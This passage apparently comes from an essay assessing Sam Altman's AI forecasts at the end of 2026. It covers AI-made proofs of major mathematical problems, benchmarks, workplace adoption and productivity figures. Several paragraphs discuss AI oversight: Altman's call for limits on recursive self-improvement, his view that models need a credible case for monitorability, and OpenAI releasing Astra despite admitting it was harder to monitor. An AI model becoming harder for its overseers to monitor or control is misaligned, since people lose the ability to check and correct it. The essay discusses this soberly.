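Altman's defenders can point out that he has sometimes played down expectations, which a pure salesman would not do. In December 2024 he predicted that after AGI "the world mostly goes on", as Heath reported for The Verge. In January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, he told fans to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025). His admission to Senra that timelines had been too aggressive is even stronger evidence, because investors would much prefer to hear that customers will change their habits soon.

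He has also called for outside control. In New Delhi he proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so his concern about safety was not just a response to it. In September he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible argument that people can monitor and control it.

By December, Altman wanted limits on recursive self-improvement. His confidence was "not super-high" that a company could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people. He described himself as a natural-born accelerationist who had come to this view with regret. About a week earlier, he and Brockman had also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. He said on the podcast that these limits need not be permanent, because he expects people to get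 smarter too.

OpenAI has backed up some of this with decisions that slowed its own work. It paused the training involved after the attack on Hugging Face, and it delayed Astra to add safety tests. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than any interview. But OpenAI released Astra even though it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones and called this a serious decline.

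Altman's warnings can also work as advertising. In the interview where he urged caution, the day before Astra's release, he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and said they would be sobering for everybody. Common limits would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so a company near the front may lose little by slowing down. Altman anticipated this objection in July, when he said a slowdown must not become a way for big companies to shape regulation in their own favour, or look like collusion between them. Some critics suspected the opposite motive and called OpenAI's April policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to a Fortune headline.

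The December proposal is still too vague to settle the argument. Stanciuc describes an agreement between AI companies, while Sanders describes a limit that governments would impose. In the words quoted, Altman talks about "how fast and how far" self-improvement may go but gives no number for either. OpenAI's planned autonomous AI researcher would be a large step towards the process he wants to restrict, so a good test of his sincerity would be whether he accepts a limit that delays it.

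Capping how much smarter than people AI may become is also difficult because it requires a way to measure "smarter". A regulator who capped average ability could allow a model far better than any human at breaking into computers if weaker skills, such as folding laundry, brought its average below the cap.

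## How had his forecasts fared by December 2026?

Two of Altman's forecasts from the Berlin interview run to the end of 2026, so they can be judged almost conclusively in early December. He expected progress in 2026 to be about as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and he expected models that would have looked "quite surprising" in September 2025. His forecast about discoveries runs to about September 2027 and his famous forecast runs to 2030, but events in mathematics have already tested both. His forecast about 30 or 40 percent of the economy's tasks has no date.

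### Were the models surprising?

GPT-5 and the models of late 2026 took some of the same tests:

| Test | GPT-5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 9.9% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 94.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon), 93.8% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| MindCube-Tiny (picturing a scene) | 56.3% | 84.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 90.6% (Hy4), 83.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 85.7% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | |
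| METR's time horizon | 2 to 3.5 hours | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | About a working week |

The gain on GPQA Diamond looks small only because GPT-5 already answered most of the questions correctly. GPT-5 got one question in seven wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got about one in 27.

Forecasts written down beforehand are a fairer test of how surprising these large gains were. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The proof came in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Even so, experienced forecasters gave only a 10 percent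 chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

Events with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen, so that miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters were careless. But they had a year's more information than anyone had at the time of the Berlin interview, and the result still surprised them. Someone shown the same proof in September 2025 would almost certainly have been at least as surprised, so Altman was right.

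Measured by METR's time horizons, progress in 2026 was also about as fast as Altman expected. In November the horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which is between the 131 days METR had measured for the period since 2023 and the 89 days for the period since 2024.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The forecast about discoveries depends on whether AI supplies the decisive idea for a problem that specialists had long failed to solve. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is a good example.

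A hall has a thousand clocks, each showing a whole hour from one to twelve, and a long list of rules such as "this clock must be three hours ahead of that one". If all the rules can hold at once, finding the right settings is easy. You set one clock, use the rules to set the clocks linked to it, then the clocks linked to those, and start again from another hour if a rule is broken. If the rules link all the clocks, this takes at most twelve attempts. But if even a few rules are inconsistent with the rest, using one bad rule early on can make all the later settings wrong.

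Khot conjectured that, with enough positions on each clock, it is NP-hard to tell a list in which 99 percent of the rules can hold together from one in which only 1 percent can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, which very few computer scientists think possible.

Suppose you want to divide people into two groups so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are separated. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible result. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless all those other problems are easy too. The conjecture also implies similar limits for a large family of problems.

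OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results, and attributed them to an internal model. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that began training on 28 August and had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. The proof's paper is dated 23 September, so if the same model found the proof, it did so within four weeks of the start of its training.

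People contributed mostly the question and the earlier literature. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but this one may have come about differently.

The best early reading of the proof comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Earlier attempts had relied on a few well-studied codes, which are ways of writing information down with enough redundancy that a simple test can detect errors. This proof depends on a new code, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness", according to Aaronson. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed GPT-6 Astra to work out what one part of the construction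 was meant to do.

So the decisive idea appears to have come from the model, which makes this strong evidence for Altman's forecast. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published exactly what its staff typed into the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is far more famous, but it is a less clear case of AI working alone.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. Riemann connected such errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points are complex numbers, which can be plotted on a plane. Riemann thought that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, they all have a real part of exactly 1/2 and so lie on one straight line. If he was right, the formula's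 error for one million must be below 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

Mathematicians had known that each of these zeros lies less than 1/2 from the line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that, before the full proof, AI had shown that none is more than 3/8 away. Claude had also tried to prove the hypothesis itself and failed, but the attempt produced a new partial result that Anthropic published.

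Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had been working on it with Claude, and by his account the main pieces came together between early October and mid-November. His plan drew on a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One of the proofs of that version uses functions that vanish to a high order at many points. Checking that a function does so requires differentiation, which works for polynomials but has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge knew of a small, simplified setting where a substitute for differentiation worked, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation for primes.

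Claude then went well beyond him. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it proposed a chain of about √X "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum up to one million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and did not yet fully understand the argument.

He released it as 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. Almost all claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out, so the checking mattered as much as the announcement. Volunteers checked the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves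 this statement and not a similar-looking one, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed.

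The proof is therefore correct, but Alpöge and Claude discovered it jointly. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude found much of what made the approach work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Altman's forecast is about AI doing what humans cannot, so the Unique Games proof is better evidence for it than this better-known proof.

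### How far did it go?

These successes were part of a series. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August, the Navier–Stokes result in September and the large release in October.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that a model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and that a Lean version confirmed the proof the next day. The conjecture, a 1991 problem, concerns how sharply waves can focus. When ripples from many stones meet on a pond, they can pile up at one spot for an instant. The conjecture says, roughly, that the pile-ups are much milder when averaged over time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every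 dimension. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs, produced by their models, that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Leslie Valiant had posed the question in the late 1970s, and many computer scientists regarded it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

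The next day, OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply two large square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. OpenAI's October release had brought it down to 9/4, and the AI's November proof showed that it can't go any lower. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means around a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, many experts had been extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent would turn out to be 2.

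On 2 December, Anthropic posted a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller part of that space into itself, as spinning a globe leaves its axis in place. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and computer checkers accepted a formal version. The five-page paper names Claude as its author.

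Outside mathematics the evidence is thinner. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 final answers right, for under $3 each on average. The researchers had first marked several of these answers wrong, but the errors were in the human solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. This is impressive work, but people could do it too, and every question was already well defined, whereas a large part of a physicist's job is deciding what to calculate.

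In a more awkward case, from biology, Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and scientists use to edit genes. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time employment.

CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the find "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not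 see them. Even if the agents worked independently, people had apparently made the find first, so it isn't an example of something humans could not do. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did.

### Does "had not" mean "cannot"?

The 167 years without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis don't show that people couldn't prove it without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been checking it for months, and Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that it was looking good so far. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page draft, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If Masullo can repair it, he will have shown that a person could make the most famous discovery of 2026 without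 AI.

Specialists were also still making progress on unique games. When Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, friends urged him to publish whatever he had. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

The length of a proof also doesn't show whether a person could have found it. Most of the seventeen million lines turned out to be unnecessary, though that length looks superhuman. The invariant subspace paper is short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon, which suggests that a person might have found the proof, but no one did for decades.

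Speed is a better argument that AI has done something people "cannot". No group of people could have resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most of mathematics in under four weeks. The only useful reading of "cannot" is "could not have done in anything like the time", and by that reading AI passed Altman's test in the autumn of 2026. Reading it as "could never have done" would make the forecast untestable, because no evidence could ever be enough.

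Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize problems like Riemann's partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection.

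The autumn's proofs bear this out. When OpenAI published the October results, people had apparently understood almost none of them. A computer had checked the whole Riemann proof, but people could not yet explain why the theorem was true. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

The medallists' point limits what the proofs are worth to mathematicians so far. It weakens Altman's forecast much less, because he was predicting that AI would make discoveries. It would matter more for the test that he and David Deutsch agreed on, in which an AI has to solve quantum gravity and also explain how it did so.

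Skill in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that can definitely be tested. Both views leave it uncertain whether the skill will extend to ordinary office work, since much of that work has no definite test.

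### What can AI do at work?

Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 or 40 percent of the economy's tasks. Two benchmarks test AI on paid work in different ways.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on single pieces of professional work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the paid freelancer's.

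The Remote Labor Index is a closer test of Altman's forecast than GDPval, because a client pays for a finished project. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one clear request, and somebody has to write that request, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could take over the job. Epoch AI also tried six recent models on real tasks from its own office, and none passed by its standard for employees, which suggests that AI could not yet take over those jobs either.

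AI is further behind in physical work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure it, although cooking, nursing, building and cleaning make up a large part of the economy. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but a robot doing a plumber's job would need the sense of space that GPT-6 Astra still lacked in some tests.

### What do people use it for?

Altman's forecast was about tasks that "get done by AI", so evidence that AI can do a task is not enough to test it. Counting the people who use AI at work would not settle it either, because using AI for an hour does not mean that AI has taken over an hour of work.

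Some workplaces already rely heavily on AI. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman recalled in October that when OpenAI's coding agent Codex went down, staff had to wonder what would happen if they could no longer work without it. Few firms resemble OpenAI, though. In the interview that 虎嗅网 translated, Altman compared the slow change elsewhere to the way many people kept going to Blockbuster's video shops when Netflix would already post them DVDs.

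Productivity figures give a rough check. If AI did 30 percent of all work, measured by hours, and people produced the same output in the remaining time, output per hour would rise by 43 percent. If AI did 40 percent, it would rise by 67 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, a 43 percent rise would take about 17 years, even if AI caused all of the growth.

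The check is imperfect, because people may use the time they save to supervise AI or to do work that is poorly measured in the statistics. But a change as large as the one Altman imagined would be hard to miss, and it had not appeared.

### The forecasts and the verdicts

| Forecast | Test | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in 2026 about as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | Growth in METR's time horizons | Horizons doubling about every 110 days, against 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024 | Right |
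| "Quite surprising" models by the end of 2026 | Feats that written forecasts placed much later | Riemann proof in 2026, against forecasts of 2035 and 2050 | Right |
| AI discoveries beyond unaided humans "very plausible" by about September 2027 | AI supplies the decisive idea where specialists had long failed | Unique Games proof in October 2026 | Right, about a year early; a strict "cannot" is untestable |
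| By 2030, models that do "things that we ourselves cannot do" | The same, in at least some field | More than 100 open problems resolved within weeks | Already met in mathematics; surpassing people in general remains open |
| AI does 30 or 40 percent of tasks in the "not very distant future" | Share of working hours that AI takes over | No model up to Epoch AI's standard on its office tasks; productivity up 2.1 percent | Not yet met; with no date, it cannot fail |
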